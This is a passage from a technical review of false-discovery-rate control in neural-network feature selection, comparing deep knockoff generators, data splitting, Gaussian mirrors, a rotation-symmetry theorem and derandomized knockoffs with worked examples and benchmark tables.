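where $(u, \tilde u)$ is the pair $(x, \tilde x)$ after a swap. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions before and after the swap, and it is zero only if they are identical. For the 80% heads generator, it is $0.4\log 4 - 0.1\log 4 \approx 0.42$. The same densities serve for every swap, because DDLK only has to evaluate them with the values exchanged.

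With 100 features there are $2^{100}$ possible swaps. KnockoffGAN and Deep Knockoffs sample them at random, which may miss the few that would reveal a problem. DDLK learns a swap probability for each feature and trains these probabilities to make the divergence as large as possible, so the generator trains on the worst swaps found so far. A further term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards randomness in the knockoffs given the features, to prevent the generator from copying them. The generator can still memorize the features if $\lambda$ is too low, and the FDR can exceed its target if $\lambda$ is too high. In simulations with normal features, the false discovery proportion stayed close to the target for most settings with $\lambda \le 0.1$.

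*DeepDRK* (Shen, Yan and Zhao, 2024) explains why copying is a persistent problem. A valid knockoff of feature $j$ is a new draw from the distribution of $x_j$ given the other features. With continuous features, each combination of the other features normally occurs only once in the data, with a single value of $x_j$. A flexible generator that overfits the sample therefore learns to return that value.

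DeepDRK trains several networks to find swaps that violate the swap property, because Shen and colleagues found that using a single worst-case swap did not ensure the property. Its loss compares distributions along many random directions and penalizes differences between the distances that the swaps produce. Another term keeps the networks from all producing the same swaps, and a third penalizes dependence between the features and the knockoffs.

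Shen and colleagues observed that the swap loss and the dependence loss work against each other in every deep generator they examined. The dependence loss fell briefly and then rose quickly as training reduced the swap loss. DeepDRK therefore makes one more adjustment after training:

$$\tilde x^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde x + \alpha\, x^{\text{other}},$$

where $x^{\text{other}}$ contains the features of a randomly chosen other example. Suppose a feature and its knockoff both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the correlation falls only to 0.87, but the knockoff's variance falls to 0.68, which violates the swap property. The theory accordingly requires $\alpha$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of examples $n$.

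Newer generators use diffusion models, which learn to turn pure noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. *DiffKnock* (2025) combines a diffusion model that generates knockoffs with a neural network that computes the knockoff statistics. Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model is trained without two competing networks, which removes one source of instability. However, the knockoffs must still depend on the example's real features in the right way, in addition to being realistic.

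*Knockoffs for the Mass* (Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) avoids much of this difficulty by assuming a known structure. It gives an efficient algorithm for Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution by specifying which variables depend directly on which others. For a mixture of normal clusters, the procedure draws a cluster for each example from the probabilities implied by the example's features, then generates knockoffs using the formula for that cluster's normal distribution. The knockoffs are exact if the assumed structure and its parameters are correct.

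### When the learned distribution is wrong

Romano and colleagues found two distributions of 100 features for which second-order knockoffs fail. In the first, a multivariate Student's $t$-distribution with three degrees of freedom, all the features of an example share a random scale, so they tend to be extreme together. In the second, 30 randomly chosen features of each example equal the same random number and the other 70 are zero. Any two of the 100 features are then strongly dependent, although their correlation is only 0.29.

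With 200 examples and a target FDR of 0.1, second-order knockoffs had an FDR above the target for both distributions, and deep knockoffs stayed within it. The scores came from ridge regression, which uses only the inner products of the columns with one another and with the response. Second-order knockoffs match the inner products of the features on average, but in a sample of 200, a few extreme examples can dominate the inner products of the real features, and the Gaussian noise in the knockoffs does not become extreme in the same examples. As a result, null features probably get large weights more often than their knockoffs do.

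Knockoffs can work well even when they are generated from the wrong family of distributions. Second-order knockoffs performed about as well as exact ones on a mixture of three normal distributions with the same mean, and on simulated genetic variants that take only the values 0, 1 and 2. According to Fan, Gao and Lv (2023) in *ARK*, there is overwhelming empirical evidence that knockoffs still work when the distribution is estimated.

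When inexact knockoffs cause harm, it is usually because null features score higher than their copies too often. If a null feature's statistic is positive 60% of the time, there are 1.5 positive null statistics for every negative one, but the filter's estimate allows for only one. A target false discovery rate of 0.1 can then become an actual rate of about 0.15.

Barber, Candès and Samworth, in *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018), turn this argument into a bound. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of feature $j$ given the other features, and let $Q_j$ be the distribution assumed in making the knockoffs. The error for feature $j$ is

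$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^n \log \frac{P_j(x_{ij})\,Q_j(\tilde x_{ij})}{Q_j(x_{ij})\,P_j(\tilde x_{ij})},$$

where both distributions are conditional on the other features of example $i$. For a null feature, this is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the actual arrangement of the two columns over the swapped one. If $P_j = Q_j$, the odds are even and the error is zero. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$, the odds that the statistic is positive are at most $e^\varepsilon$ to 1.

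The knockoff+ rule then keeps the expected share of null features with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ among those it selects at or below $q e^\varepsilon$. For the whole list,

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le q e^{\varepsilon} + \Pr\big(\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \varepsilon \text{ for some null feature } j\big).$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the first term is 0.122, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the knockoffs get worse. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) proves a bound of the same form for a knockoff method that selects transformations, such as comparisons between pairs.

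An $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 is hard to meet because the error adds up over all the examples. If the generator assumes that the fair coin lands heads 51% of the time, $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ over 500 examples averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.63, so it exceeds 0.2 in about half of all data sets. Estimating the chance of heads from 500 flips typically gives an error larger than one percentage point. With 50,000 flips, the typical error would be about 0.2 points, and $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ over the same 500 examples would average about 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Extra examples are therefore valuable even without a response, since making knockoffs requires only the features.

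The bound holds for any feature score, including one designed to exploit the generator's mistake. Changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 51% would barely affect a linear regression, so the actual FDR could stay very close to its target. But no general bound could be much tighter. If a feature's error is at least $\varepsilon$ with high probability, Barber, Candès and Samworth can construct a selection method whose FDR is exactly $q$ when $Q_j$ is correct and roughly $q(2 - e^{-\varepsilon})$ or more when $P_j$ is correct. For $q = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the second value is about 0.118.

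### How the generators compare

Shen and colleagues tested five generators on 100 features drawn from a mixture of three normal clusters. The fifth, sRMMD, compares distributions using a smooth version of ranks. The target FDR was 0.1, and the table shows averages over ten sets of cluster proportions.

| Generator | FDR, 200 examples | Power, 200 examples | FDR, 2,000 examples | Power, 2,000 examples |
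|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffGAN | 0.390 | 0.971 | 0.118 | 0.973 |
| Deep Knockoffs | 0.735 | 0.999 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| sRMMD | 0.720 | 0.998 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
| DDLK | 0.772 | 0.971 | 0.725 | 1.000 |
| DeepDRK | 0.116 | 0.791 | 0.081 | 0.973 |

The high power of Deep Knockoffs, sRMMD and DDLK means little here, because most of the features they selected were null. If 20 of the 100 features were relevant, as in the earlier benchmark from Sudarshan and colleagues, selecting all 100 would give a power of 1 and an FDR of 0.8. With 2,000 examples, KnockoffGAN had the same power as DeepDRK and an FDR only slightly above the target.

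DeepDRK and KnockoffGAN both exceeded the target FDR when Shen and colleagues increased the correlations between neighbouring features in two steps. With 2,000 examples, DeepDRK's FDR was 0.12 and then 0.19, while KnockoffGAN's was 0.16 and then 0.25. Shen and colleagues nevertheless write that DeepDRK consistently controls the FDR apart from a few cases with small samples.

On some other data, KnockoffGAN has a different weakness, which is low power. On four skewed distributions with 200 examples each, its power ranged from 0.17 to 0.70, with an FDR between 0.05 and 0.09. DeepDRK's power on the same data ranged from 0.44 to 0.78, with an FDR of up to 0.12. Shen and colleagues also simulated responses from the real expression levels of 100 genes in 10,000 cells. With a linear response, KnockoffGAN had a power of 0.86 and DeepDRK 0.90. With a response built from the hyperbolic tangent, KnockoffGAN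 found almost nothing, while DeepDRK had a power of 0.73 and an FDR of 0.08.

These figures conflict with the earlier comparison by Sudarshan and colleagues, who also used 100 features and a mixture of three normal clusters. They found that DDLK kept the FDR at its target and had much higher power than KnockoffGAN, Deep Knockoffs and auto-encoding knockoffs. KnockoffGAN had low power and exceeded the target FDR. A plot of two randomly chosen features showed that its samples missed some of the clusters in the data, a GAN failure called mode collapse. The samples did not match even the means and covariances of the data.

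One referee objected to this comparison in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Deep Direct Likelihood Knockoffs* (2020). The referee argued that mode collapse means training failed, so the paper had compared a model that trained successfully with one that did not. The meta-reviewer rejected the objection because Sudarshan and colleagues had used a reference implementation of KnockoffGAN and searched over a grid of settings.

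Later results suggest that the collapse was not inevitable. Shen and colleagues used the same cluster centres, nearly the same correlations and, in their main test, the same proportions. They made the effects 15 times weaker because all the generators had high power and a low FDR at the original strength, which is hard to reconcile with KnockoffGAN's failure at that strength in the paper by Sudarshan and colleagues. With the weaker effects and 2,000 examples, KnockoffGAN had an FDR of 0.11 and a power of 0.98, while DDLK had an FDR of 0.70. The two groups also computed their feature scores differently, and each was testing its own generator against competitors. The results show that the same generator can succeed or fail on nearly the same data, depending on how researchers train and use it.

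In a test with real responses, Shen and colleagues analysed 80 metabolites in 546 samples from a study of inflammatory bowel disease, using DeepPINK to compute the scores. With DeepDRK's knockoffs, they selected 23 metabolites, 19 of which (83%) had published support. With KnockoffGAN's, 12 of 14 (86%) had support. They found support for 47 metabolites in all, so if all 47 are among the 80, about 59% of a random selection would be expected to have support. They selected more metabolites with DeepDRK, but published support cannot establish which list has the lower false discovery proportion.

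Sudarshan and colleagues applied four generators to hospital data on COVID-19, with 37 features and a target FDR of 0.2. With DDLK they selected ten features, eight of which doctors judged clinically relevant. With KnockoffGAN they selected four, and the doctors judged all but age relevant, so their judgement may not be a reliable test. At this target, the knockoff+ rule given in the paper selects either no features or at least five, so it cannot have produced the lists of four from KnockoffGAN and auto-encoding knockoffs.

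### Checking the knockoffs

A direct check of the swap property compares the features and knockoffs before and after a swap, using examples the generator did not train on. Romano and colleagues use four measures. One compares covariances, so it misses differences in higher moments, such as skewness. The others are MMD, the energy distance (which compares average distances within and between the two samples) and a nearest-neighbour test, which pools the samples and finds the share of points whose nearest neighbour comes from their own sample. The expected share is 1/2 if the distributions are the same and higher if the test detects a difference.

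Whether a test detects invalid knockoffs depends on which features it swaps. Suppose two features are correlated and their knockoffs are a fresh draw from the same joint distribution. Swapping both features with their knockoffs leaves the overall joint distribution unchanged, so the test detects nothing. Swapping only the first feature destroys the correlation within each pair and reveals that the knockoffs are invalid. Romano and colleagues therefore also test a swap of a random half of the features. A random swap can still miss a fault that affects only a few of the possible swaps. A NeurIPS referee suggested testing the worst swaps that DDLK learns during training, since these are the most likely to reveal a fault.

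A distance can also miss differences between distributions when there are many features. Sudarshan and colleagues told the NeurIPS referees that the MMD test had low power, and a referee recommended training a classifier to distinguish the original data from the swapped data. The swap property fails if the classifier does better than chance on new examples, but a chance result may mean either that the knockoffs are valid or that the classifier is too weak. *When Knockoffs fail* (Blain, Thirion and colleagues, 2024) uses such a classifier as a diagnostic and proposes repairing faulty knockoffs by building them from models that predict each feature from all the others.

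Exact copies of the features pass all of these tests, so analysts also need to measure how strongly each knockoff depends on its own feature. Low correlation alone does not show that the knockoffs are usable, because the features and knockoffs together may still determine one another almost exactly.

Knockoffs that fail a test for the swap property sometimes still control the FDR, and the test does not measure how far the FDR will exceed its target. A more direct check is to keep the real features and simulate a response from a few of them, so that the analyst knows which features are null and can estimate the FDR by repeating the selection many times. Shen and colleagues simulated the features as well, and found that the null features' statistics were roughly centred on zero for DeepDRK but shifted upwards to some extent for the other four generators.

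The simulated response may be a less demanding test of the knockoffs than the real one. If 20 relevant features have strong effects and the method selects them all plus two null features, the false discovery proportion is only 9%. If no feature is relevant, selecting the same two null features makes it 100%. For this reason, a NeurIPS referee asked Sudarshan and colleagues to report tests in which every feature is null, which in the referee's experience are better at exposing approximate methods. They had run such tests but found that they revealed no more about the differences between generators than tests with 20 relevant features.

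## False discovery control without knockoffs

The knockoff filter needs copies of the features only to give each null feature a statistic that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Data splitting and Gaussian mirrors are designed to produce the same symmetry without copies, so the analyst doesn't need to know or learn the features' joint distribution.

### Comparing two halves of the data

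Dai, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting*, divide the examples into two random halves and fit a model to each. The two models give feature $j$ the signed scores $a_j$ and $b_j$, which could be its weights in two linear models. The combined statistic is

$$M_j = \mathrm{sign}(a_j b_j)\, f(|a_j|, |b_j|),$$

where $f$ increases with both sizes. It can be their sum, their product or twice the smaller one. With the sum, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give a statistic of 1.3, and scores of 0.2 and −0.1 give −0.3.

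A relevant feature tends to have two large scores with the same sign. For a null feature, suppose $a_j$ is distributed symmetrically about zero. Since $b_j$ is computed from different examples, it is independent of the sign of $a_j$, so the two signs agree half the time. Only one of the two scores has to be symmetric. Both must be signed, so the length of a feature's first-layer weight vector, which is never negative, cannot be used.

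The cutoff is the smallest $t > 0$ for which

$$\frac{\#\{j : M_j < -t\}}{\#\{j : M_j > t\}} \le q.$$

This is essentially the knockoff rule without the added 1, so its FDR can likewise reach 50% or more when every feature is null.

With valid knockoffs, the signs of the null statistics are also independent of one another, which data splitting does not ensure. Suppose 100 null features have large statistics whose signs always agree. Half the time all 100 are positive, and counting the negative statistics gives an estimate of zero false positives. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that the null statistics are only weakly dependent, and prove that the FDR is at or below the target in the limit as the number of features grows.

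Symmetry is harder to ensure. For linear models, Dai and colleagues run a lasso on one half of the data, then refit the selected features on the other half by ordinary least squares. If the lasso selected every relevant feature, the least-squares weight of any null feature it also selected is normally, and so symmetrically, distributed around zero.

Using a penalized model on both halves can fail. Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the response equal the first feature plus noise. Minimizing half the average squared error plus $0.05\,\|w\|_2^2$ gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.23 in a large sample. The second feature is null, but the penalty spreads weight across correlated features, so its weight is positive in both halves, and more data makes this false agreement more likely.

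A neural network can share weight between correlated features in the same way. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) notes that in high dimensions the required symmetry fails outside standard linear regression, and that splitting the data can lose too much power when examples are scarce. Dai and colleagues found that splitting the data into equal halves gave the highest power, and they recover much of the lost power by combining many random splits. *PRADAS* (2026) instead chooses the split ratio from progressively revealed data, and its FDR guarantee is also asymptotic.

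### Gaussian mirrors

A Gaussian mirror gets two scores from the full data set by adding noise to one feature at a time. It replaces feature $X_j$ with the pair

$$X_j^+ = X_j + c_j Z_j, \qquad X_j^- = X_j - c_j Z_j,$$

where $Z_j$ is standard normal noise. If a linear model gives the pair the weights $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$, the mirror statistic is

$$M_j = |\beta^+ + \beta^-| - |\beta^+ - \beta^-|.$$

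The sum of the weights is the model's total weight on the real feature, and their difference is its weight on the noise $c_jZ_j$. Weights of 0.3 and 0.2 give a statistic of $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$, while weights of 0.3 and −0.2 give −0.4. The statistic's magnitude is always twice the smaller of the two absolute weights, and its sign is positive if the weights have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. It therefore has the same form as a data-splitting statistic.

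The noise level $c_j$ has to make $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ uncorrelated for a null feature. In a linear model, this happens when the noise has the same variance as the part of the feature that the other features cannot explain. If they explain 75% of the variance of a feature with variance 1, $c_j$ should be about 0.5. With much more noise, the weights of a null feature would tend to agree in sign, and the method would underestimate the number of false positives.

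In *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020) choose $c_j$ by minimizing a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. They score each input by multiplying the weights along each path from it to the output, then summing over all paths. One version trains a separate network for every feature, so 500 features require 500 networks, while data splitting requires two. A faster version adds noise to all the features at once and trains a single network.

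The proof of symmetry covers only linear models with normal noise, so the evidence for networks comes from simulations. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 correlated normal features and a cubic response, the faster version had an FDR of 0.08, against a target of 0.1, and a power of 0.79 after a screening step. DeepPINK had an FDR of 0.15 and a power of 0.32.

Results were worse with real genetic variants from 292 tomato plants and simulated responses. With a target FDR of 0.2 and 2,000 variants, the two versions had FDRs of 0.30 and 0.35, compared with 0.24 for DeepPINK. Xing and colleagues call the excess for the first version slight, although its FDR was about one and a half times the target. The first version had higher power than DeepPINK, at 0.86 versus 0.45.

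### Symmetry from rotation

Sawaya returns to data splitting and proves, under strong assumptions, that null features have symmetric scores in a deep network. The score of feature $j$ after $t$ training steps is the sum of the network's slopes with respect to that feature over the $m$ examples:

$$\xi_j^{(t)} = \sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\partial f^{(t)}(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}.$$

Training one network on each half of the data gives two such scores. The combined statistic and the cutoff come from Dai and colleagues, and the experiments set $f$ to the smaller of the magnitudes of the two scores.

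The proof relies on rotations of the features that do not affect the response. Suppose there are three features and only the first affects the response. Rotating the other two, so that each becomes a mixture of both, leaves the response unchanged. If the rotation also leaves the joint distribution of the features unchanged, the data set has the same distribution before and after. The distribution of the initial first-layer weights is also unchanged if they are independent normal draws with equal variance.

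Training preserves this symmetry. A gradient step changes the weights into each first-layer unit by adding multiples of the examples' feature vectors. Those multiples depend on the features only through the weighted sums that enter the first layer. If the features and the weights rotate together, these sums stay the same, so the updated weights rotate too. The weights' distribution is therefore unchanged by rotation after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later one. The gradient scores are combinations of the first-layer weights, so they have the same symmetry.

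As a result, the part of the score vector unrelated to the response is equally likely to point in any direction. Each coordinate of a random direction in a high-dimensional space is approximately normal with mean zero. In Sawaya's theorem, the score of a null feature, multiplied by $\sqrt n$ and divided by the length of this part of the vector, approaches a standard normal distribution as the number of features $n$ grows. The length is unknown, but it is the same for all features, and rescaling all scores equally does not change which features pass the cutoff.

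The argument holds after any number of training steps fixed in advance, even if training has not converged or found a good solution. Sawaya notes that using the same data to choose when to stop requires a separate argument.

### What the theorem assumes

The response may depend on the features in any nonlinear way, but only through weighted sums that are few relative to the number of features. Each sum can include many features. The first layer must be fully connected, which excludes an ordinary convolutional network applied directly to pixels, but later layers can have any structure. The starting weights must not depend on the data, so the theorem does not cover pretrained networks.

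The assumption about the features is the most restrictive. Their joint distribution must stay the same under every rotation that preserves the weighted sums that the response depends on. This allows heavy tails and dependence between examples, but it excludes many discrete features, such as most genetic variants. If the variances are finite, a null feature also cannot be correlated with any other feature. In that case, a null feature cannot act as a proxy for a relevant one, as the bedside lactate reading does in the hospital example, and the false agreement in the penalized regression above cannot occur.

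Bounding the FDR requires a further assumption about how well the scores rank the features. In the group with the largest statistics, which is a fixed share of all features, enough must be relevant and have positive signs. At a target FDR of 0.1, more than 82% of the group must be relevant, even if every relevant feature has a positive sign. Since the group grows in proportion to the total number of features, the theorem does not cover a disease for which only 20 genetic variants matter as the total number of variants grows. The assumption also fails early in training, when the scores contain little information, although the null scores are already symmetric.

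The sign argument works under a weaker condition than full rotational symmetry. It needs only that reversing the signs of any set of null features leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and that the two halves of the data are independent. By the same reasoning, the null statistics then have independent random signs given their sizes. With 1 added to the numerator of the cutoff rule, the knockoff+ proof would bound the FDR for any number of features, without an assumption about ranking. Independent features that are symmetric about zero meet the symmetry condition even if they are not normal. Training with Adam, which breaks the rotation argument by scaling each weight separately, would also be allowed. But the condition still excludes null features that are correlated with other features.

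### Tests with 500 features

Sawaya tested the method at a target FDR of 0.1 on 500 features, half of them relevant, with 20 runs per setting. The table lists the FDR, then the power, for independent normal features. The first three rows show data splitting with a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which processes its inputs in sequence. A fully connected first layer was added to both the convolutional network and the LSTM.

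| Method | 2,000 examples | 1,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.075 / 0.830 | 0.060 / 0.186 | 0.087 / 0.031 |
| Convolutional network | 0.094 / 0.998 | 0.075 / 0.546 | 0.087 / 0.057 |
| LSTM | 0.101 / 1.000 | 0.072 / 0.637 | 0.047 / 0.040 |
| DeepLINK | 0.089 / 0.999 | 0.065 / 0.467 | 0.019 / 0.003 |
| Neural Gaussian mirror | 0.086 / 0.851 | 0.131 / 0.658 | 0.242 / 0.380 |

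With 2,000 examples, all the methods had an FDR near or below the target, and the LSTM and DeepLINK found nearly every relevant feature. The LSTM's FDR of 0.101 is well within random variation of the target. With 500 examples, each network in the data-splitting method trained on only 250, and the method found at most about 6% of the relevant features. DeepLINK found even fewer, although it does not split the data.

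The neural Gaussian mirror was the only method with substantial power at 500 examples, but its FDR was 0.242. The excess is too large and consistent to be chance. However, Sawaya reduced the method's computation by discarding at least half of the features in advance, estimating the dependence measure from a subsample and trying only six noise levels. These shortcuts may account for some of the excess. When Xing and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 examples and 500 features, 30 of them relevant, the FDR was usually below 0.1.

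A second set of features followed independent $t$-distributions with three degrees of freedom, which have heavy tails. Independent features keep their joint distribution under every rotation only if they are normal, so this design violates the rotation assumption, although Sawaya lists it among those that satisfy it. The $t$-distributed features do meet the sign-reversal condition, and the FDR stayed below the target with 2,000 examples. The plain network's power fell to 0.363, compared with 0.843 for the LSTM and 0.870 for DeepLINK.

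Sawaya also tested correlated features that the theorem doesn't cover, and reports that the FDR stayed under control. The correlation was 0.5 between neighbours and halved with each further step. This is a mild test, because the relevant features were the first half of the list, so only the few null features next to the boundary were noticeably correlated with a relevant one. If the relevant features had been scattered through the list, many more null features could have substituted for them.

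The choice of simulated response also helped the method. The method sums slopes, so positive and negative ones can cancel, and a feature that acts only through its square scores near zero if its distribution is symmetric. The main term of the simulated response was $(u-2)^2$, where $u$ is a weighted sum of the relevant features. Its average slope in $u$ is −4, whereas the average slope of $u^2$ would be zero. Sawaya acknowledges that such cancellation reduces power but does not affect error control. In a three-class problem with 4,000 examples and 400 features, power was close to zero for every network tested.

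### Whether the guarantee is the first

In the abstract, Sawaya claims the first theoretical guarantee of FDR control "within such a general deep learning setting". In the discussion, Sawaya claims more broadly that it is the first such guarantee for multilayer networks. The broader claim is wrong, because model-X theory already guarantees FDR control for any network that treats features and knockoffs alike, at every sample size and for any number of relevant features, as long as the analyst can make exact knockoffs. In reviewing earlier work, Sawaya also states that DeepPINK has finite-sample control when its knockoffs are valid.

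The new result is a guarantee for the input gradients of a network trained on the original features alone. It does not require exact knowledge of the features' distribution, but neither do knockoffs if that distribution is rotationally symmetric. When the examples are also independent, the signs of the features are independent given their absolute values, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. Copies that keep each absolute value and redraw each sign at random are therefore exact knockoffs, however heavy the tails, and they have the stronger model-X guarantee. The new result does not apply to correlated genetic variants, but knowledge of how the variants are inherited can still help an analyst make good knockoffs.

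## Correlated features, repeated runs and tests with known answers

Suppose a data set records body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the response depends on temperature. After rescaling, the two columns are exact copies, so both are null, like the two lactate readings with an error-free device. A method that controls the FDR should select neither. A lasso may keep either one, because its error term depends only on the sum of the two weights and its penalty is the same for weights of (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6).

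Keeping one of the columns, as the lasso does, makes sense for prediction. If an analyst deleted both because both are null, the model would have no temperature data.

Knockoffs cannot separate the two columns either. The first column always equals the second, and the swap property requires this to stay true when the first column is swapped with its knockoff. The knockoff must therefore be an exact copy of the feature, so any difference between their scores is due to chance.

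### Features with a correlation of 0.95

Real measurements are rarely exact copies. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, enough data will show whether one or both matter. But as described earlier, equal-correlation Gaussian knockoffs must then have a correlation of at least 0.9 with their own features. Suppose the correlation is exactly 0.9 and the response depends on $x_1$ alone. The model's four inputs have correlations with $x_1$ of 1 ($x_1$ itself), 0.95 ($x_2$), 0.95 ($x_2$'s knockoff) and 0.9 ($x_1$'s knockoff). All four predict the response almost equally well, so noise can easily change which one scores highest, and this lowers power.

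Much of this loss would occur even without knockoffs. In an ordinary least-squares regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$, a correlation of 0.95 multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1 - 0.95^2)$, or about 10. It therefore takes about ten times as many examples to estimate the weights as precisely as if the features were uncorrelated.

One remedy is to test the two features as a group, as Deep-gKnock does, but if the group is selected, we still don't know which of its features matter.

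Another remedy is to choose better individual knockoffs. Most researchers had tried to make each knockoff as weakly correlated with its own feature as possible. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, show that this can destroy power. The problem already exists in the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.5, where each knockoff has zero correlation with its own feature. The formulas for the two knockoffs contain the same noise term, so subtracting one from the other gives

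$$\tilde x_2 - \tilde x_1 = x_1 - x_2.$$

If the response is $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise, a model can predict it equally well from the two features or from their knockoffs. The lasso penalty does not favor either pair, because the absolute weights add up to 2 in both cases. Each relevant feature is therefore as likely to have a negative statistic as a positive one. Large negative statistics also make it harder to select any other feature.

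Spector and Janson prove that this can happen on a large scale. Their theorem covers normal features that all have the same pairwise correlation of at least 0.5, and a linear response with normal noise. With the least-correlated knockoffs, power then approaches zero for almost every feature score.

They propose making each feature as hard as possible to reconstruct from the other features and the knockoffs. One version minimizes the total variance of the least-squares weights on features and knockoffs. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, this raises the correlation between each feature and its own knockoff from 0, where the regression has no unique solution, to about 0.42. With $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, each weight then has a variance of about $1.56\,\sigma^2/n$, compared with $1.33\,\sigma^2/n$ in a regression without knockoffs.

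The drawback is that each knockoff resembles its own feature more closely. In simulations with correlated features, Spector and Janson often found much higher power with the new knockoffs, and the least-correlated ones were at most very slightly better. Both kinds satisfy the swap property, so they have the same FDR guarantee. But nearly identical features remain difficult even with better knockoffs. When the correlation between features is 0.95, the same criterion gives knockoffs that have a correlation of 0.94 with their own features, and each weight has a variance of about $14.6\,\sigma^2/n$.

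These results also bear on Deep Knockoffs, whose training favours the kind of low correlation that Spector and Janson found harmful.

### Why repeated runs select different features

Training a network involves several random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. When features are correlated, many networks that weight them differently can predict equally well, and the random choices help determine which of these networks training produces. Knockoff methods also draw the knockoffs at random.

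In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs, five times each, changing only the starting weights between runs. They scored the importance of every pixel in three ways and reported that the scores did not correlate between runs. Averaging the scores over all epochs (passes through the data) in each run raised the correlation considerably for the digits but only a little for the photographs.

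They also report that scores were less stable for features with weak signals, but this follows partly from their definitions. They define a feature's signal strength as its mean score across runs and its instability as the standard deviation of those scores divided by that mean, so a low mean automatically raises the instability.

Gyawali and colleagues studied feature selection using a network based on DeepLINK and simulated data sets of 1,000 examples with 500 features, 25 of them relevant. For each data set they tried three network depths and 100 penalty strengths and saved the scores after each of 300 epochs, which gave 90,000 sets of scores. The usual practice is to take the set with the lowest cross-validation error. They compared this with two averages, one over the 500 sets with the lowest error and the other over 500 sets sampled by statistical leverage, which measures how strongly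 one observation can influence a fitted model.

| Scores used | Power |
|---|---|
| Lowest cross-validation error | 0.527 |
| Average of the 500 with the lowest error | 0.559 |
| Average of 500 sampled by leverage | 0.600 |
| Best single set in hindsight | 0.615 |

These figures are for the middle of five signal strengths. The FDR stayed under control, and averaging made the lists from five random starts more similar. Similarity here is the number of features two lists share divided by the number on at least one of them. The hindsight figure cannot be achieved in practice, because finding the best set requires knowing which features are relevant. But it shows that the network that predicts best need not be the best for selecting features.

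Averaging scores preserves the knockoff guarantee if it treats features and knockoffs alike. Choosing the set of scores that selects the most features would break the guarantee, because that choice would favour positive statistics.

On a data set of 7,596 protein measurements, the lowest-error network selected 46 features at a target FDR of 0.2, and the two averages selected 60 and 61. Averaging over every epoch and penalty strength selected only 8, probably because many of the networks were poorly trained. On the diabetes data, the leverage average and the lowest-error network both selected six features, although Gyawali and colleagues claim higher power for both averages on all three real data sets. Selecting more features is also only indirect evidence of higher power.

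### Averaging over knockoff draws

A new draw of knockoffs can change the list of selected features even when training is perfectly stable. A simple remedy is to run the filter many times and keep the features selected in at least half the runs, as Liao and colleagues do with repeated training. For repeated knockoff draws, earlier theory could bound the expected number of false discoveries under such a rule, but not the FDR.

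Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, restore the FDR guarantee by giving each selection a weight. In a run with $p$ features and threshold $T$, feature $j$ gets

$$e_j = \frac{p}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -T\}}$$

if the knockoff+ rule selects it, and zero otherwise. They call this an e-value. An e-value normally has a mean of at most 1 for a true null hypothesis, but here it is enough that the e-values of all null features add up to at most $p$ on average. This follows from the proof for knockoff+, which shows that the number of null features selected, divided by 1 plus the number of null features with $W_k \le -T$, is at most 1 on average.

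The next step is to average each feature's e-values over all the runs. If $\bar e_j$ is this average, the method finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ features satisfy

$$\bar e_j \ge \frac{p}{qk},$$

and selects those features. Each null feature on a list of length $k$ adds $1/k$ to the false discovery proportion. By the selection rule, $1/k$ is at most $q\,\bar e_j / p$. Adding this up over all null features gives at most $q$ on average, so the FDR is at most $q$. The proof needs no assumption about how the runs depend on one another, which matters because they all use the same data.

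Suppose there are 100 features and three runs, each with a target of 0.1. In two of the runs, the filter selects the same ten features and no statistic is at or below $-T$, so each selected feature gets an e-value of 100. In the third, it selects those ten and ten others, with one statistic at or below $-T$, so all twenty get 50. The first ten features average 83.3 and the other ten average 16.7. With a final target of 0.2, selecting ten features requires each to average at least 50, and selecting twenty requires each to average at least 25, so the method selects the ten features that appeared in every run.

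With a final target of 0.1, it would select nothing, because selecting ten features would require averages of 100. Using a stricter target in the individual runs than in the final step lets the runs disagree somewhat, and the guarantee holds for any combination of the two targets.

In Ren and Barber's experiments, the method had power comparable to ordinary knockoffs, and its lists varied much less. It requires training a model for every knockoff draw. If each model also starts from new random weights, the averaging covers both sources of randomness. A nonempty list must still have at least $1/q$ features, because no average can exceed $p$. A stable list can also be wrong, since poorly made knockoffs can favour the same null features in every run.

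### Planted signals and tree-based methods

With simulated data, researchers know which features a method should find. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) planted nonlinear signals in data sets with 1,000 examples and up to 2,048 features. They compared about 20 methods and did not propose one of their own.

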